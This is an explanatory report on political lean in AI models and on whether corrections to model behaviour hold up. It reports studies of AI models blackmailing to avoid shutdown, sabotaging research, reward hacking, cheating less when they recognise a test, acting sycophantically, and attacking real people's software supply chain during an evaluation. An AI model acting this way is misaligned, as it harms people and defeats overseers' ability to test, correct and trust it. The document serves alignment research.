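The gap varied a lot by topic. Fulay and colleagues' regression implies that the truthful models gave left-leaning statements about labour unions 0.23 more points than right-leaning ones, but only 0.07 more on climate change. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored 0.15 points higher. (Reward points have no fixed meaning, so these numbers are only useful for comparing topics.)

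Political content in the training data can't explain the lean, because the researchers removed it before training. They found it by searching for political keywords and reading the matches, which made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets.

This is an early result from small models, and it concerns scores rather than written answers. It also lacks a control in which the same models are trained to prefer the false statements. If those models leaned left as well, learning to prefer the truth couldn't be the cause.

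### Where the link could come from

One possibility is that the models had already picked up a slant in pretraining. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, looked for one by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability the model gave each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts from far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts from social-democratic parties. The results for base models and their instruction-tuned versions were highly correlated, so Lerner and Yvon attribute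 the difference to pretraining. However, a model may predict a text badly because its style or subject is rare, so high perplexity doesn't necessarily indicate disagreement with the text.

If a slant in the pretraining data is responsible, the link between truth and left-leaning positions is accidental. A developer could in principle remove the lean without making any true statement less likely, although the correction could still have side effects through shared weights. The experiment with reward models built on Llama and Gemma also suggests that pretraining is responsible, because the models' values differed even after identical preference training.

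Another possible explanation for the lean is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to score negations lower. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but showed no clear relationship to the lean on the other three datasets. Word choice is therefore an unlikely general explanation, but a model this simple would miss differences in tone. In one of the published pairs, the left-leaning statement is hopeful, saying that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one is critical, saying that subsidies waste money.

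If style were the cause, correcting it might improve accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a way to make reward models less sensitive to format, such as lists and bold text. Language models trained with the corrected reward models were more truthful in three of four settings. The intervention targeted format rather than politics, so this is only weak evidence about correcting political tilt.

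The explanation that should worry developers most, that some facts really do favour one side, doesn't seem to account for the lean. A model that has learned why the climate is warming might score some statements about climate policy higher as a result. But if facts like this caused the lean, it should have been strongest on climate change. In the truthful models, it was over three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and science can't settle how much power unions should have.

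The correlation could instead arise because people who write accurately tend to share certain political views. Fulay and colleagues cite research on partisan differences in trust in science and susceptibility to misinformation. On the character explanation, a model that learns to write like a careful science writer could also adopt that writer's typical politics. A developer could try to break this association with training examples in which careful, accurate writers hold conservative views. But where the facts support one side, removing the lean means making the model's answers less accurate.

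Part of the measured lean may also be sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. This shift was eight times as large as the leftward shift for a left-leaning asker. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80, although six models is a small sample. One possible explanation is that the models answer as if a left-leaning person is asking unless told otherwise. If so, adding conservative arguments to the training data would not fix the cause, and a developer should work on sycophancy first.

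### Four definitions of neutrality

The SciQ data include a good test case, a question about what is primarily to blame for recent global warming. Scientists agree that the dataset's answer, "human actions", is correct, but many voters don't.

Fidelity to evidence requires the model to give the answer the evidence supports plainly, even if it upsets people. It is little help with questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) also points out that a model can deceive people using only true facts.

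**Equal treatment of mirrored requests** is measured by comparing the model's responses to opposing tasks, such as writing an essay that blames humans and one that blames natural cycles. Anthropic's version also calls for evidence of similar strength on both sides. Here the evidence isn't equally strong, so a model can get a perfect score only by overstating one case or understating the other. The definition also doesn't cover the original question, which has no opposing version.

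**Declining to take sides** means describing the main views without choosing one. A user who asks what causes global warming therefore gets no answer. It doesn't guarantee balance either, because a model can slant the description. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But in preliminary results, answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party when ChatGPT could draw on past conversations, apparently through what it emphasised.

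**Equal approval** is Stray's proposal. An answer should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same share of each. If $a_L(y)$ and $a_R(y)$ are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning people who say that answer $y$ fairly includes their perspective, the model should choose the answer with the largest value of

$$\min\left(a_L(y),\, a_R(y)\right)$$

With some invented survey results, this could work out as follows.

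| Answer about the cause of global warming | Left approval | Right approval | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that humans are the cause | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| Says so, then fairly explains sceptics' arguments and why scientists reject them | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Describes both views and draws no conclusion | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The least informative answer wins. If another 10% of right-leaning readers had found the second answer fair, it would have won instead, and the model would have been both neutral and accurate. This is plausible, because people can find an answer fair without agreeing with it. A developer can therefore measure, one question at a time, whether equal approval reduces accuracy. Stray presents the method as a default for when nothing more specific is known, and says it won't always give the ideal answer.

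Whether a model seems balanced also depends on who is judging it. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues. All but Grok were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, although Americans tend to see most of the same companies' models as liberal. A correction aimed at the American midpoint could therefore create a tilt in Sweden, whereas the correct answer to a factual question, such as what causes global warming, is the same in both countries.

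The definitions conflict much less on other kinds of question. If studies disagree about how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment, both an accurate answer and a neutral one have to report the disagreement. The risk to accuracy is mostly on questions where the evidence strongly favors one side but the public is divided.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

Both companies make an exception for settled facts. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These rules are sensible, but someone has to decide which questions they cover, and partisans disagree about that too.

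OpenAI's political bias evaluation, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

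Anthropic still uses its 1,350 mirrored pairs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user.

| Does the company report... | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
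|---|---|---|
| Political refusals? | Yes, as one of the five faults | Yes, as a separate score |
| General helpfulness? | Not with the bias results | Yes, including refusals of harmless requests and many ability tests |
| Factual accuracy? | Not with the bias results | Yes, on general factual questions |

Anthropic's figures are more useful for finding side effects. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in the main test. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers than Mythos 5 but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert low-harm falsehoods. The card doesn't connect these results to political training, and the two Mythos models differ in many other ways. Anthropic would have to compare versions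 of one model with and without the political training to find out what that training did.

Outside tests give less favorable results. Schaul (2026) put contested political questions to several models for the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* According to an AInauten article of the same title, answers were limited to 30 words, and GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. The 30-word limit makes it harder to cover both sides, but Gemini usually did. The test measures which side the arguments support but not how good they are, so a model could improve its score by adding a bad argument for the other side.

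### Training for balance and helpfulness together

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct slant without making a model evasive. They tested models on matched topics, such as socialism and capitalism, for sentiment consistency and helpfulness consistency. Sentiment consistency is high if the model uses similar framing and rhetoric for both topics, and helpfulness consistency is high if it gives direct, substantial answers. A model can do well on sentiment consistency alone by hedging everything, or on helpfulness consistency alone by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user wants.

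They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on about 500 prompts for each measure. For the sentiment prompts, another model first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The reward was then

$$r = r_{\text{bias}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

where $r_{\text{bias}}$ is highest for an answer midway between the two, and $r_{\text{help}}$ is small for fence-sitting. Suppose an evasive answer gets 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a useful answer with a slight slant gets 0.8 and 1. Multiplying gives 0.1 and 0.8, so evasion earns very little. Adding would give 1.1 and 1.8, and the evasive answer would keep more than half as much reward as the useful one.

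The training raised the model's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5%, its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, and its score on Anthropic's mirrored pairs from 82% to 98%. As a welcome side effect, the model's exchange rates between the lives of different racial groups moved much closer to equality. When Phan and colleagues instead gave Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness prompt, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

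So a model doesn't have to become less helpful to become balanced. It could still become less accurate, because the reward has no term for accuracy. If the left-leaning and right-leaning answers disagree about a fact, the midpoint may be false. Phan and colleagues say that their method leaves consensus positions alone, but their main results don't test this. A developer could multiply in a third score for accuracy, so that a false answer gets no reward even if it is balanced and helpful.

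### Is false balance worse than an uncorrected slant?

People who worry most about slant can point to its effect on voters. Stray describes an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with several models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. That is more than Donald Trump's winning margin in the 2024 popular vote. The researchers told the models to include their own subjective thoughts, so ordinary use may have less effect, but did not ask them to persuade anyone. Critics also doubt the companies' tests. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, disputes OpenAI's conclusion that bias mostly appears on emotionally charged questions, and says it got biased answers to neutral ones. One of its questions asked which party was more responsible for a government shutdown and required a one-word answer, so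 it measures a forced choice more than ordinary behaviour.

Those who fear false balance reply that a model isn't necessarily biased because it shifts people's opinions. Stray notes that a model trained never to change anyone's vote would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that any aligned model will lean left, so fully correcting the lean would make the model less aligned. That seems too strong, given that Phan and colleagues made a model both more balanced and more helpful. Another concern is who decides what counts as balanced. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that pressure to make models more conservative to please officials would undermine trust.

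A July 2025 executive order requires AI systems that the US federal government buys to demonstrate both "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reported that it wasn't clear how companies could comply.

Concerns about slant and about false balance are both valid, but they mostly apply to different questions. Slant is a problem when a model selects arguments or frames a choice between values, and correcting it there needn't change any factual claims. False balance is a problem on questions with a known answer. Developers can check for it by testing the model before and after the correction on two sets of factual questions, one with correct answers that are awkward for the left and the other with correct answers that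 are awkward for the right. If accuracy falls on either set, the correction has changed what the model tells users about the facts.

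## Can a tilt survive a correction that passes its tests?

A corrected model can pass its tests and still show the old behaviour in situations the tests leave out. The clearest demonstrations involve faults that researchers implanted, but models that pass one test of social bias also often fail another. Newer models are harder to test because they often detect tests.

### Three repairs that looked successful

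Dubiński and colleagues examined three proposed repairs for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. They asked repaired versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and then asked the same questions in prompts that resembled the bad training data. They call misbehaviour that appears only in response to such prompts conditional misalignment.

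One repair was to mix ordinary, helpful conversations in with the insecure code. Another was to train on the insecure code first and on helpful conversations afterwards. To test both repairs, the researchers added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string (text inside a program). The questions still had nothing to do with code.

The remaining repair presented the bad behaviour as permitted, for example by having users request insecure code for teaching purposes. For this repair, the researchers placed each question inside a note about preparing materials for a class.

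| Repair | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution (20% insecure code) | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilution (20% insecure code) | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Users request the insecure code | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Diluting the insecure code with other data mostly hid the misalignment. On the plain questions, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned even when insecure code made up 90% of its training data, but the coding prompt still drew out some misaligned answers when the share was only 5%. Reducing the share of insecure code also didn't always make answers safer. When the researchers asked the model what it would wish for, misaligned answers became less common over part of the range as the share rose.

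Training on good data afterwards is closest to what a developer does on finding a tilt in a finished model, and on the same coding prompt it worked far better than dilution. The remaining misaligned answers came mostly from two of the eight questions. But a rate as low as 0.41% is easy to miss. If a share $p$ of a model's answers is bad, the chance that $n$ answers include no bad ones is

$$(1-p)^n$$

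If the probability of a bad answer is $p$ = 0.0041, a developer who collected 200 answers would have a 44% chance of seeing no bad ones, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures apply only if the developer uses the coding prompt, which only someone who knew about the insecure code would think to do.

The results for permitted behaviour are the most relevant to value tilts, because one of the eight questions asks about gender roles. GPT-4.1 normally rejected fixed roles for men and women. With the note about class materials, it replied that women belong in the kitchen. (GPT-4o was much less affected, with 0.3% misaligned answers.)

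### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting is another way to present bad behaviour as permitted. The developer trains the model with a system prompt that requests or explains the behaviour, then removes the prompt after training. This should work if the character explanation is right.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Training with this prompt suppressed misbehaviour when the model later had no system prompt, but the prompts that brought it back were hard to predict. The model gave misaligned answers even under harmless prompts, including one that described it as "maximally truth-seeking". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not.

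In another case, GPT-4.1 learned from its training data to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would, while an inoculation prompt instructed it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, models trained with this inoculation prompt almost never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without it. When the inoculated models were given that prompt again, they nearly always called themselves Hitler, and some did even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A differently worded inoculation prompt had this effect only when the later prompt was very similar to it.

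Dubiński and colleagues think that fine-tuning reduces a model's error on bad examples by making the model worse both in general and specifically in contexts that share features with the examples. The repairs undo most of the general change but may leave some of the context-specific change.

The researchers also point out that the repairs can still be worthwhile, since they often eliminate misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and reduce it on others. Two variants of inoculation did better than the rest. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested them with the inoculation prompt restored. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after training on another model's answers, but only about 12% after training on its own. With harmless or opposite prompts, the version trained on its own answers gave none. Training a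 model on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

The other variant, which adds written reasoning to the training answers, cut DeepSeek's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers without the reasoning cut it to 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only the last 3.2 percentage points of the drop.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

A similar problem appeared in 2025 with reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. The team then gave the models ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task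 with tools.

The gap also appears without an implanted fault. Anthropic reports that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, and that adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts substantially reduced agentic misconduct, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. The charity's developer could make the same mistake by correcting the model only with chat examples when staff also use it as an agent to read a folder of proposals and draw up a shortlist.

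Inoculation prompting worked better for Anthropic than for Dubiński and colleagues. It reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's tests, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and always reasoned before answering, both of which helped in the smaller experiments. Reward hacking may also be less strongly associated with bad character than insecure code or a Nazi persona. But Anthropic didn't test its models with the inoculation prompt in place, the condition in which Dubiński and colleagues found the most misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

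### Stereotypes behind fair answers

Language models pick up stereotypes from ordinary text without anyone implanting them, so these stereotypes are a better match for accidental tilts. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with GPT-4, which appeared to have no stereotypes. When a question about people didn't include enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

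GPT-4 then took an indirect test, in which it labelled each word in a list with one of two groups. It assigned all eight positive words, such as "marvelous", to "white" and all eight negative ones to "black". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the score as the sum of the shares of words in each category that match the stereotype, minus 1. Random labels would average 0, and GPT-4 scored 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum. In an example with school subjects, it labelled five of seven humanities "girl" and five of seven sciences "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

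Bai and colleagues also tested decisions, since labelling words does no harm in itself. They had GPT-4 write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Across eight models, decisions followed 19 of 21 stereotypes, although the bias was weaker than in the word test. Asking GPT-4 directly whether women are bad at managing would not have revealed this bias, because it overwhelmingly disagrees with such statements.

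The pattern has lasted beyond these old models. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found an average association score of 0.61 for race. Stronger associations also predicted discriminatory medical decisions. Both studies show that a model can pass a direct test of bias and fail an indirect one, but neither compares a model before and after a correction, so they can't establish that safety training left these stereotypes in place.

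Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to study how models reach their answers. In the original test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys and usually respond more slowly when the pairings go against a stereotype. A model has no comparable reaction time, so Lee and Lai counted the tokens it used to reason before answering. They told each model to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, or the reverse, and then asked which category a name such as "Steve" belonged to. They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of the request.

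Four of the models generally reasoned for longer when the instruction went against the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on all six tests about race and gender, and refused 21% of all requests. Of o3-mini's few refusals, 85% came when the pairing went against the stereotype.

The extra reasoning tokens are weak evidence of a value tilt, because the instruction dictated the answer. All five models also reasoned for longer when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the extra tokens could reflect an unusual instruction more than any attitude towards women or Black people. This pattern would give a developer reason to test the model's decisions, but it would not yet establish a fault to correct.

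It isn't clear whether reasoning weakens such stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that it does in some cases, but Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

### Models that recognise a test

Comparing a model before and after a correction assumes that it behaves the same way in the test as it does in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often state that an interaction is a test, speculate about its purpose, and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

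Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic looked for such an effect by examining the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model found that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

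*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the other tempting tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws. This was a quick experiment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the results hold up, the tempting tasks made the model look more honest than it was.

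OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction when Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its performance one way if the stated purpose was correct and the other way if it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

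A retrained model may pass its tests simply because it has become better at guessing what the developer wants to see. In an earlier experiment, training models to be sycophantic made three out of four models more likely to recognise a test, so a correction could plausibly affect recognition too. Tests for value tilts are often easy to recognise. Two proposals that are identical except for their location are an obvious test of bias, and the initials of the Implicit Association Test appeared in 16% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning texts.

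A model's bad behaviour can do harm even when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

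For these reasons, developers can't rely on fixed tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining them with monitoring of real use, simulated deployments, and audits in which people try to make the model fail. But monitoring is becoming less dependable. Another AI model typically reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

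### Do implanted faults behave like accidental tilts?

Dubiński and colleagues knew which prompts to try because they had chosen the bad data. The faults they trained into the model were also extreme, so a single answer could reveal one. An accidental tilt is usually milder and shows up only in the average of many answers, so one that depends on context is harder to find than these experiments suggest.

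On the other hand, an accidental tilt may not depend on one context. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3's liberal lean belongs to its general assistant character. A tilt that broad should show up on most tests. Behaviour can also spread beyond the context that caused it, as OpenAI's goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

The training method may also matter. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale fine-tuning on example answers, whereas companies also use reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone picked up some context-dependent strategies but didn't become more broadly misaligned.

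Still, accidental triggers are plausible. Companies assemble post-training data from different teams and suppliers, each with its own format and style. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Murray and colleagues in which models learned false connections between format and content from such data. If one supplier's examples are all tables and happen to favour cities, a model could learn to favour cities mainly when it sees a table. The implanted faults show that a correction could leave such a connection in place, but not how often this happens.

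### What a test of removal should vary

Most of the evidence suggests that tests should vary the same few things. Topic and format mattered in the experiments with poisonous fish recipes and insecure code, and the kind of task mattered after Anthropic's safety training. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models' political leanings changed with the language of the prompt. Conversation length has been studied less, but Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from their usual character over long conversations, so a test should include some requests late in one.

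The developer should also report results for each context separately. Suppose the charity's correction worked in English but left the tilt at 70% in Spanish, and that 100 of the 1,000 test pairs are in Spanish. The overall result would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%. A balanced model could easily score 52% on 1,000 pairs, so the correction would appear to have worked. The Spanish results alone would show the problem, because a balanced model would almost never score 70 out of 100.

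Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With five options each for topic, format, language, task and length, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and testing 100 pairs in each would take 312,500 comparisons. But 25 well-chosen combinations can cover every pairing of two options, such as Spanish with a table, in 2,500 comparisons. This smaller test could miss a tilt that requires three conditions at once. A developer who has the training data can narrow the search with SURF, a tool by Murray and colleagues that uses the structure of post-training data to look for unintended behaviours.

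Real requests are another good source of tests. The charity's developer could take proposals that staff have already submitted, change only the location, and run both versions in separate conversations. These tests would cover the formats, languages and tasks that staff use. Because each conversation would contain only one version, the model would have much less evidence that it was being tested.

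## Does teaching principles work better than correcting the behaviour itself?

A developer who finds a fault can train the model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations, but the fault may remain in other situations. The developer can instead teach the principles behind the good behaviour and rely on the model to apply them. When Anthropic compared the two, teaching principles worked much better. Other research supports this only in part. It isn't clear that the principles themselves cause the improvement, and teaching them broadly also changes behaviour that a narrow correction is meant to leave alone.

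### Harmful acts in staged dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is about correcting a fault called agentic misalignment. In the tests, a model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and finds that a harmful act would protect its goal or its own existence. In one test, it learns from company emails that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, and Claude 4 models sometimes responded with blackmail. Two other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Agentic misalignment is far more extreme than a political slant, but the developer faces the same choice between teaching principles and correcting the behaviour itself.

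Anthropic considered three explanations for the behaviour. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other skills might have had a bad effect that spread. The third possibility was that the safety training didn't cover situations like these, so the model reverted to patterns from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model misbehaved largely because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Their most direct evidence comes from a version of the sabotage test in which they changed the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt called it something other than Claude, which makes sense if safety training had mostly improved the Claude character and left the model's idea of other AIs unchanged. However, the rate was still quite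 high under the name Claude.

They also argue that if later training had caused the fault, more of it should have made the fault worse, but misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness.

### Good conduct and good reasons

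Anthropic first tried correcting the behaviour directly. It generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 answers in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those answers. This had surprisingly little effect.

The researchers then generated new answers to the same kind of dilemma with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, but in the new ones it spent more effort explaining its ethical obligations. (These were explanations in the answer itself, since the model's private reasoning was switched off.)

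Finally, they tried examples in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security specialist at a power company asks whether automated defences should be able to act on more of the grid without human approval. The model discusses why the approval rule exists, suggests ways to speed up approval, and declines to pick a threshold itself.

The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over the three tests.

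| Extra training data | Tokens | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with good reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about 1/28 of the data. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. That result matters more because the advice looked nothing like the tests, so the model couldn't pass by matching them to similar training examples.

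Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of training a model on dilemmas that resemble the test. It and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained this way. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. Part of Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate also depended on recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 0% to about 7% when Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested.

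### What the final rewrite contributed

Kutasov and colleagues also tested which steps in producing the advice mattered. Claude invented a dilemma for the user, improved the wording of the request, and drafted an answer under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution. Then a fresh copy of Claude read the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Without the improved requests, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. So putting the user in the dilemma did little by itself. The unrewritten answers can't have been terrible, since Claude had already drafted them with the constitution in mind.

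Anthropic concludes that reasons matter more than actions. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because a rewrite can change the recommendation, the tone and the values in an answer as well as its reasons. The extra instruction for the test-like dilemmas has the same problem because it named the values the model should express. A cleaner experiment would keep every recommendation fixed and vary only the explanation.

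### Documents and stories

Anthropic also tried to change the habits from pretraining more directly. It took a base model and continued training it on generated documents, such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model then had a short round of ordinary SFT. With a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. (These figures come from the blackmail test alone and from a model with much less training, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

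Documents taught the contents of the constitution better than chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats full of unfamiliar facts might teach it that the assistant makes things up. But a model can know the constitution without adopting it. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

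Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can change what a model learns from later examples. They wrote two specifications that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons. One favoured cream cheese over Brie because it is affordable, and the other because it is American. They trained one copy of a Llama base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification came to prefer affordable art, fashion and transport, while the other expressed more pro-American political opinions.

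Training examples are usually compatible with several principles. Suppose the charity's developer trains a model on pairs of equally good proposals, with the city project winning half the time. The model could learn to judge projects on merit or to give each side an equal share. Both principles fit the training examples, but they lead to different choices when one project is plainly better. Documents that explain why location shouldn't count could push the model towards judging on merit. They could also introduce a new tilt, as in the cheese experiment, where fine-tuning data that contained no politics produced political opinions.

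Li and colleagues then used the method on agentic misalignment. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced the average rate of harmful acts from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. The documents' advantage shrank with more fine-tuning data. In the second model, it had almost disappeared by 80,000 examples with written reasoning, so the documents may partly work by reducing the number of examples needed.

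### Do the reasons make the difference?

Anthropic ran or supported most of the experiments that favour teaching principles, so tests by other groups and well-controlled comparisons are especially important evidence.

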